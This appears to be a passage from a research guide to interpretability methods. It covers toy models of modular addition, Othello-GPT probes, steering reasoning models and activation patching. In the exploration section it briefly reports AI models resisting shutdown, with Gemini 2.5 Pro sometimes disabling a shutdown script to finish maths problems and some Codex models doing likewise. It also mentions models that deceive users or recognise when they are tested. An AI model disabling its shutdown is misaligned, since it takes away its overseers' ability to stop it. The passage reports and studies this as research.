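The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. If they are directly opposite, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and the factor is zero, so the network can't distinguish a pair that adds up to 8 from one that adds up to 10. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the constant-attention network, which got only 32.8 per cent of sums right when they restricted it to a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores on each circle. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, which might have fairly satisfied someone who had tested only that formula.

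The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. They found a clear transition from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future study.

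Zhong and colleagues also found the Clock in a network like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, so their results don't refute the original explanation. But they show that a correct explanation of one network may be wrong for a very similar one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a more general one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. If this is right, some findings do carry over between networks, but they are more abstract than the original explanation.

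Some recent work on toy models is useful mainly for what it shows about methods. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a frequency analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents: 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$, and their product is $3^5$, or 5. When researchers analyse the network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies matter and the algorithm becomes readable.

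### How the advice changed

Nanda's getting-started guides of 2022 and 2023 recommended toy models and algorithmic tasks to newcomers. The papers he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023) also covered the basics of transformer circuits, induction heads and grokking. This was reasonable advice for someone with little computing power, because a one-layer network needs little to train. A researcher can also check an explanation of modular addition against every possible input. There were also fewer alternatives, because the models available for study showed little of the behaviour that concerns safety researchers, such as deception.

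In his 2025 career guide, Nanda lists work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on grokking, among the field's past fads. By a fad he means a line of research that is popular for a year or so and makes some progress before people find its limitations and move on. Newcomers catching up on the literature may not realise that the field has moved on. He thinks researchers have already learned the main lesson, that such networks are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models.

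Nanda puts two other kinds of work on the list. One is finding circuits of attention heads and layers, as in the study of Mary and John. So many papers have done this that a new one should use the circuit to show something less obvious about the model. The other is small improvements to SAEs. He describes all this as nudges and tells readers to go ahead if they have a good reason to disagree. He also thinks beginners can ignore fads during their first throwaway projects.

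Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, recommends that researchers who want to follow their curiosity start in a "robustly useful setting". This is a setting that looks worth studying from several points of view, often because it resembles future AI systems in some important way. Examples are how reasoning models work toward an answer, cases of deception by deployed models, and whether models have goals or beliefs. The team excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms. It considers them so artificial, and so different from frontier models (the most capable current systems), that a researcher could easily spend a project on quirks that don't generalise.

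The team allows exceptions for projects with a convincing North Star (a real goal the project serves) and proxy task (a measurable test of progress toward that goal). Model organisms are the clearest case. The team is enthusiastic about those with one specific safety-relevant property, as in auditing games, where researchers search for a model's hidden goal. It is less enthusiastic about those meant to represent misaligned future AI in general. A model trained to keep a word secret is good for comparing methods of finding the word, but a researcher who studies it to learn how models keep secrets may only learn what that particular training did.

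Google DeepMind also points out that when a model is very different from future systems, facts about it are rarely useful in themselves, and the main contribution is usually evidence about which methods work. People who study small models can aim to provide that evidence. In the modular addition work, for example, the more useful lesson for them might be that a formula with a 75 per cent fit can be wrong.

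The case against toy models is plausible, but it rests largely on the experience of one team. *The Clock and the Pizza* supports it. Induction heads are evidence against it, because researchers found them in models with at most two layers and later in much larger ones. Those small models were trained on ordinary text, so the training data may matter more than the size. If so, GPT-2 Small is a better choice than a model trained on modular addition, although Google DeepMind excludes both.

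Frontier models also have disadvantages. Their owners usually keep the weights private, so even the Google DeepMind team could not properly investigate why some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted shutdown. Most researchers must therefore use models with published weights. Nanda warns that the best of these change often and use different conversation formats. The wrong format may make a model's behaviour slightly worse and corrupt the results without the researcher noticing.

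### Training a model to be easier to understand

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a single neuron may draw on hundreds or thousands of inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, which leaves each neuron with far fewer connections to trace.

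They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted the training text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned both models to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they removed only the circuit from the sparse model, it did much worse on the task, which suggests that the model depends on those parts. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so its size depends on the accuracy required.

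*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, far more than in the dense models it tested, which included Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the usual way.

These results are the best recent argument for continuing to study artificial models. Leo Gao, who favours aiming for a full understanding of networks, and his colleagues have shown that small circuits are possible in a model that handles some real text and code, which makes it less artificial than a network that can only add. However, a sparse model may not work in the same way as the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges", which are linear maps between the activations of a dense model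 and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. A computation can start in one model and finish in the other, and still predict text well. A researcher might therefore find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to test it in the dense one. The tests would still be necessary, because good predictions don't show that two models compute them in the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks both answered perfectly but used different algorithms.

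Cost is another objection. Google DeepMind acknowledges progress on models designed to be interpretable but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models. The 16-fold reduction is in circuit size, not training cost, so it doesn't resolve this objection. For now, a researcher could develop a method on sparse models and then try it on a dense model, where a failure would also be informative.

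### What each kind of model can show

| Kind of model | Example | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model trained on an algorithmic task | The network that adds modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Whether an explanation holds for every possible input, and how a method can mislead | Whether a language model, or even a similar toy network, uses the same algorithm |
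| Small language model | GPT-2 Small | How attention heads and layers process real text, with quick and cheap experiments | How a frontier model reasons at length or carries out a complex task |
| Weight-sparse transformer | The sparse models of Gao and colleagues | Whether a model that handles some real text can have small, readable circuits | How an existing dense model does the same task |
| Model organism | A model trained to keep a word secret | Whether a method can find a property that researchers know is there | Whether the method would find a similar property that arose naturally |
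| Frontier model or large open model | A reasoning model that deceives its users | What causes a behaviour that matters in practice | Whether the explanation is complete, since nobody knows the right answer |

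## Exploring a model before forming a hypothesis

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says that most of the work of exploration is often finding the right kind of question, which is then easy to turn into a precise hypothesis. For example, once a researcher asks where a chat model stores information about the user's prompt, the end-of-turn token is an obvious place to look. Exploring a model also teaches researchers enough about it to design better tests.

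Nanda's standard for choosing what to do next is information gained per unit time. Suppose a researcher has four equally likely explanations for a behaviour. A ten-minute plot that rules out two of them gives one bit of information. A four-hour training run that rules out all but one gives two bits, but the plot gives twelve times as much per minute. Early in a real project, nobody can calculate this rate, because the right explanation probably isn't on the list yet. But researchers can notice how long it has been since they last learned something, and Nanda bases his working rules on that.

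### Time limits and records

His rules for exploration are unusually specific:

- Make a new plot every few minutes, if the experiments run quickly enough.
- Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, stop and think of alternatives that might give the same information sooner.
- When stuck or confused, set a timer for five minutes and write down possible explanations or next steps.
- As a beginner, change approach after two hours without learning anything, and feel free to choose another problem after two or three dead ends.
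- In later projects, change approach after about five hours without learning anything, and seriously consider changing project after two days.

Nanda also recommends stepping back every hour or two, because people often find one strange result and spend days on it. The opposite mistake is to try many things too superficially to learn much from any of them.

These numbers come from his experience as a supervisor, and they suit experiments that run in minutes. Someone who has to train a model first may learn nothing for two days even if the project is going well. Google DeepMind accepts that the right limit depends on how long and expensive the experiments are, but its team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working.

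Nanda recommends keeping a research log of everything the researcher tries and finds, and a separate highlights document with only the most interesting results, which makes connections between those results easier to spot. The researcher can also use the log later to check which results they had already seen when they thought of a hypothesis.

### Techniques for a first look

The easiest technique is to talk to the model and vary the prompt. This shows what the model does, and a careful change of wording is also a causal experiment. Researchers can also write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. But a new prompt often differs from the old one in several ways, such as length and tone, so a change in the model's behavior may not come from the difference the researcher meant to test.

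When a model reasons in writing, researchers can also read its chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. Google DeepMind did this to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it received a warning that the machine would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The chain of thought suggested that the model saw two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. An instruction that firm might have worked whatever the cause was, so the explanation also depends on the chain of thought. But a model can reach an answer in ways that don't appear in its written reasoning.

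Reading data is another way to explore. Nanda warns that the data behind an experiment is often bad and that its flaws can determine the result. The Google DeepMind team read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers. They found some signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and strange statements such as "My trust in reality is fading". Readers can easily mistake a rare but memorable passage for a typical one. The team also found reading much less productive before it had a goal, which is evidence against exploring with no direction.

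To find out what a neuron or an SAE element responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and look at the passages that activate it most strongly. These maximally activating examples often suggest a label within minutes, but they are extreme cases. Weaker activations may have little to do with the label, so it helps to look at ordinary examples too. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted sentences from models' reasoning into groups. To name each group, they gave a language model the 100 sentences that fitted the group most strongly and another 100 chosen at random from it.

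The logit lens shows which word a model would predict if it stopped partway through. The researcher takes the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the final matrix $W_U$ to it, as if it were the last layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", this might show "basketball" becoming the top token in one of the later layers. But $W_U$ is suited to vectors from the last layer. An earlier layer may contain the same information in directions that $W_U$ doesn't read from, so a meaningless result doesn't show that the information is missing.

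SAE features are most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, when they came across features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Some were active when it could, and others when it couldn't. When the researchers steered the model with these features, it made up answers instead of saying "I don't know", or said "I don't know" to simple questions. Without the steering, their label for the features would have been a guess based on examples. Google DeepMind advises using SAEs for this kind of discovery, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it advises building a dataset specifically for it.

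Quick probes can show in a few minutes whether activations contain information about a property, but the researcher has to think of the property and label examples of it. Probes mislead if the labels are badly chosen or if the model doesn't use the information. Both problems arose with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them to their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "A4", with no information about the rules or the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The team also trained a version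 on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. When tested, its error rate was 0.02 per cent, so the network could not simply have memorised the games.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. This was not much better than linear probes on a network with random weights, which got about 27 per cent wrong at best. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network but still about 25 per cent on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

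Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so they labelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe could now recover almost the whole board:

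| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

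$$c = m \times p$$

If the network represents $m$ as a direction, that direction means "black" on half of the moves and "white" on the other half. A linear probe can't multiply $m$ by $p$, so it has to guess the colour. About 53 per cent of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the 75.0 per cent in the table. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its success did not reveal the simpler representation. In his interview with The Inside View, Nanda argued for using probes too simple to do any computation of their own.

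Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this code. They added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations to change a square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. When they turned a disc over, the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method had done about as well, with 0.12 errors.

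The new result doesn't contradict the original one, since the colours do have a non-linear representation. Li and colleagues tested a clear hypothesis with sensible controls, but their choice of labels kept them from finding the simpler description. Exploration can help with this kind of problem. For example, some of the network's attention heads attend only to every other move, following either the current player's moves or the opponent's. Someone who noticed this in a plot might well think of trying "mine" and "yours".

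Even the better description is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues used their probes to find the earliest layer that represented the whole board correctly, and the logit lens to find the earliest layer that gave the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that the network has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty, although changing the board representation still affected its predictions late in the game.

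A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes recovered board information about as well from a one-layer Othello network as from the first layer of larger ones. But interventions showed that the one-layer network did not use this information to choose its moves, even though about 95 per cent of them were legal. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer did use it, a difference that probes alone would not have revealed.

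### What reasoning training adds

The second case began with no hypothesis. Reasoning models produce long chains of thought and do much better on hard maths problems than the base models that developers train them from. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what the extra training adds. According to Google DeepMind, whose account simplifies the history, they started by comparing the two models' predictions at every token of a text that the reasoning model had written. One common measure of the difference at token $t$ is the divergence

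$$D_t = \sum_v P_R(v)\,\log \frac{P_R(v)}{P_B(v)}$$

where $P_R(v)$ and $P_B(v)$ are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to $v$ as the next token. When the models agree, the divergence is zero. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 60 per cent, the base model gives it 1 per cent, and they agree on the relative chances of all other tokens, it is about 2.1.

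Large divergences were rare and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back to correct itself. The researchers then had the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it was fairly good at correcting itself too. This led them to hypothesize that the base model can already carry out such steps but is bad at judging when to take them. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports a similar concentration, with about 8 per cent of words accounting for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. Those words tended to come very early in the answer, where the model was planning its approach, so words like "Wait" may explain only part of the difference.

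To test the hypothesis, Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model influences when it takes each kind of step. They trained a very small SAE on 430,122 sentences of reasoning to sort the steps into categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they also trained a steering vector that makes the base model take that kind of step. While the base model writes, the SAE identifies the category that is most active in the reasoning model, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The measure of success is

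$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

The best result was on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 63.4 per cent, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 86.4 per cent, and the hybrid solved 84.4 per cent. The hybrid recovered 91 per cent of the gap while steering only 12 per cent of the tokens. Results for other pairs of models were much more mixed. A hybrid based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered only 3.5 per cent of the gap on the same problems.

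The team's controls make the best result harder to interpret. The hybrid also used a general vector, trained to capture what reasoning texts have in common, and this vector alone raised the base model's accuracy to 76.8 per cent. When the hybrid chose the category at random, it reached 77.8 per cent. So about 13 of the 21 points gained didn't require any category vectors, and about 7 depended on choosing the right category. The reasoning model also influenced the wording as well as the choice of category, because the team tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

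The 91 per cent figure was also the highest of the paper's ten results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the hybrid built from the same two models recovered 57.9 per cent of a much smaller gap. The exploratory finding that the models differ most at a few tokens looks better supported than the claim that base models can already reason.

### The case for qualitative evidence

Much of what researchers find while exploring is qualitative, such as a pattern in a plot or an odd sentence in a transcript. In their March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that such evidence may need to be more central in interpretability than people are used to in other fields. They point out that young sciences are often qualitative and become more quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that led only decades later to measurements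 such as white blood cell counts in cancer research. Spectral lines, the distinctive bands of light that elements emit, became properly quantitative when Niels Bohr connected them with the orbits of electrons.

The argument is persuasive because people have to notice something before they can measure it. In Othello-GPT, accuracy figures for black and white squares were precise but gave a misleading idea of how simple the model's encoding was. Nanda similarly warns that summary statistics discard a lot of information. He thinks that in the best research, people find something by looking closely and then confirm it with numbers. Olah and Jermyn's examples are both successes, but close observation can also mislead. Late nineteenth-century astronomers drew detailed maps of canals on Mars, but the canals were an optical illusion.

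Critics can object that exploratory work encourages researchers to make up stories after the fact. Someone who makes a plot every five minutes will have 480 after a 40-hour week. If only one in a hundred looks striking by chance, that is still about five plots. An experienced researcher can usually think of an explanation for patterns like these, and also chooses which results to show.

Defenders of exploration usually reply that it should produce hypotheses and a separate stage should test them. Nanda gives less weight to explanations devised after seeing the results, and he recommends writing down predictions before the decisive experiments and showing randomly chosen examples. Researchers at Google DeepMind want exploration to end with an objective test, while Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity for longer and uses such tests mainly as a final check. Defenders can also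 point out that starting with a hypothesis has risks, as Li and colleagues' labels show.

These replies are convincing only if the later tests could have refuted the explanation. Nanda and colleagues' test could have, because the network would have kept predicting the old moves if "mine" and "yours" had been the wrong directions. The hybrid model was a weaker test, because the general vector or the reasoning model's influence on the wording could have raised its accuracy even if the base model had learned little about how to reason.

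## Testing a claim by changing activations

An activation can contain information that the model never uses, as in the one-layer Othello network. Suppose a later layer depends on an activation $h$ only through the weighted sum $w \cdot h$, and a person's name is encoded along a direction $d$ with $w \cdot d = 0$. A probe could identify the name every time, but moving $h$ along $d$ would not affect that layer. Lan and colleagues list mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing, and advise following probes with interventions.

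The standard intervention is activation patching, which some researchers call causal tracing or interchange intervention.

### The procedure

GPT-2 Small usually prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out which components are responsible, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a similar corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer. Here the second "John" could become "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.
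2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (cache) its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one. Let the later layers continue from there.
5. Measure how far the output has moved toward the clean answer.
6. Repeat the last two steps for every component of interest.

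A common measure is the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Researchers usually normalise it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

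For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is

$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

The patch restored half of the difference between the two runs. A score below 0 means that the patched activation pushes the model further toward the wrong answer.

Patching reveals only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Both versions of this sentence call for a name, so the test won't find the components that make the model produce a name rather than a verb. This helps if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between Mary and John.

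### Restoring and corrupting

The steps above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, noising, inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising shows whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether the activation is necessary to keep it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two small imaginary circuits to explain why the two methods can give different results.

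In the first circuit, component C is active only if both A and B are (an AND gate). In the second, C is active if either of them is (an OR gate). A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching A alone gives these results:

| Circuit | Patch | A | B | C | Does the patch have an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| AND | Corrupt A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes, it breaks the behaviour |
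| OR | Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes, it restores the behaviour |
| OR | Corrupt A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

The results for B are the same. Someone who only restores activations will therefore miss A and B in the AND circuit, and someone who only corrupts them will miss both in the OR circuit. In real transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head can behave like an AND gate, and heads that duplicate each other's work can behave like an OR gate.

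For this reason, a patch that changes nothing is easy to misread. In the AND circuit, restoring A changes nothing even though A carries half of what C needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

Successful patches can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer, because its saved value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". The researcher has found one point that all the information passes through, but still has to find out where that information came from.

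Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching one component at a time while exploring, starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position and then moving to smaller parts. To confirm a circuit, they recommend corrupting everything outside it at once, using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, and checking that the behaviour survives. Causal scrubbing is a stricter method that also tests what information each part of the circuit carries.

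### Other ways of replacing an activation

Ablation doesn't require a matched pair of prompts. Zero ablation is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's average. Mean ablation removes information that varies between the averaged prompts and keeps what they share. For example, averaging a head's output over sentences with different names removes the particular name but may keep the fact that it is a name. In resample ablation, the researcher inserts the activation from another input, as in noising.

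Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between chosen prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations, because the researcher controls exactly what changes. Such patching also tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the activation. In path patching, the researcher changes the activation for only one chosen component. Suppose heads A and B both affect the score for "Mary", and B takes input from A. A might work only through B, or it might also raise the score directly while B amplifies or dampens the result. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because changing just the direct path from A to the output affects the score only in the second case.

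Attribution patching is a fast approximation for large models. It uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit difference is to small changes in an activation $a$:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}$$

One gradient calculation in the corrupted run gives estimates for all components, without a separate run for each. The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with $a$, which may be wrong for large changes, so it is safer to patch the most promising components properly afterward. Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation, though this can create an interpretability illusion.

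### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit found this way is for sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called the task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives something. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent on the same task. The gap may come from the scoring, since "Mary" can score higher than "John" without scoring higher than every other word.

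A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. To see whether the model does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching. They took the replacement activations from sentences that contain three unrelated names, such as "Alice", "Bob" and "Carol", and so have no single right answer.

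Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the scores of the two names. Three of these, which they called name mover heads, attend mainly to "Mary" from the last word and copy it to the output. Next they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend. They found four S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to "John", the subject of the second clause. These rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John" and pass on its position. Two other heads consistently push the output toward the wrong answer. They speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

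The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They then measured the average logit difference, written $F(C)$ for circuit $C$ and $F(M)$ for the full model.

Faithfulness compares the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$ when both are intact. The difference between their scores, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's score of 3.56.

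Completeness is about whether the circuit leaves anything out. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only the first will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if the researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore require

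$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, where $\setminus$ means "without". There are too many sets to try them all. The difference was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst sets they could find, it reached 3.09. That is nearly as large as the full model's logit difference, so the circuit failed its hardest test.

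Minimality is about whether every part is needed. For each part $v$, there should be a set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first matters because other heads may otherwise hide the contribution of $v$. Every part made some difference, but for some it was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

The team also tested a simpler circuit without the negative heads or the backup heads, which take over when others fail. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it did better on faithfulness than the final circuit, possibly because leaving out heads that push toward the wrong answer offset leaving out some that push toward the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem in judging circuits. The simpler circuit did worse than the final one on the completeness tests with random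 sets and whole classes, but about equally badly in the search for the worst sets.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length wasn't responsible. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

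The circuit contains only attention heads, but the model could no longer do the task when the researchers removed all the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore depends on MLP layers whose role is still unexplained.

### Evidence for the advice on prompts and metrics

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of important words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

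They first studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower, restoring the MLP layers in groups of five. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with earlier work that had located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. The peak was hardly noticeable with replaced words. Across the group sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

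In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda found some evidence that noise does more than remove information. The name movers normally give "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention on average. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads behaved normally but attended to the other name. With noise, they gave 26 per cent of their attention to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 in the sentences with swapped names, but only to 0.49 in those with noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible. However, noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since word replacement gave a sharper one in some arithmetic tasks.

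The choice of replacement also matters, because each one changes different information:

| Names in the prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Nothing (clean) |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | The names, but not the pattern of repetition |
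| Alice and Bob … Carol | The names and the fact that one is repeated |

When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers, whichever metric they used. When they changed the first two names instead, almost all their methods found all three. They recommend trying several ways of corrupting the prompt. Lan and colleagues gave similar advice in 2026 and added that researchers should track how much the results vary between sets of prompts.

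Both patching guides recommend logit difference over probability. Each component's output to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, to a good approximation, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting logit difference. If there are only two possible answers, adding 2 to a logit difference of −1 raises the probability of the right answer from 27 to 73 per cent, while adding 2 to a logit difference of 4 raises it only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. Accuracy is cruder still, because a component's effect shows up only if it changes which answer comes first.

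Measuring probability can also miss components that push toward the wrong answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted sentences, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as important. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by only 0.022 and was missed, although logit difference identified both.

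Logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the model. In the earlier example, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −2. A patch that damaged the model until it gave both names the same score would raise this to 0, for a normalised score of 0.33, without restoring any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking each answer's score separately and calculating several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

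Zhang and Nanda's advice is better tested than most advice about process, but they only restored clean activations in corrupted runs, and only in models with at most 6 billion parameters. Heimersheim and Nanda also cover putting corrupted activations into clean runs, drawing mostly on experience and using constructed examples.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, caused this backup behaviour.

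*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The researchers ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss in the top answer's score. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less.

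To measure this self-repair, researchers compare two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the right answer. The total effect of an ablation also includes the response of later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

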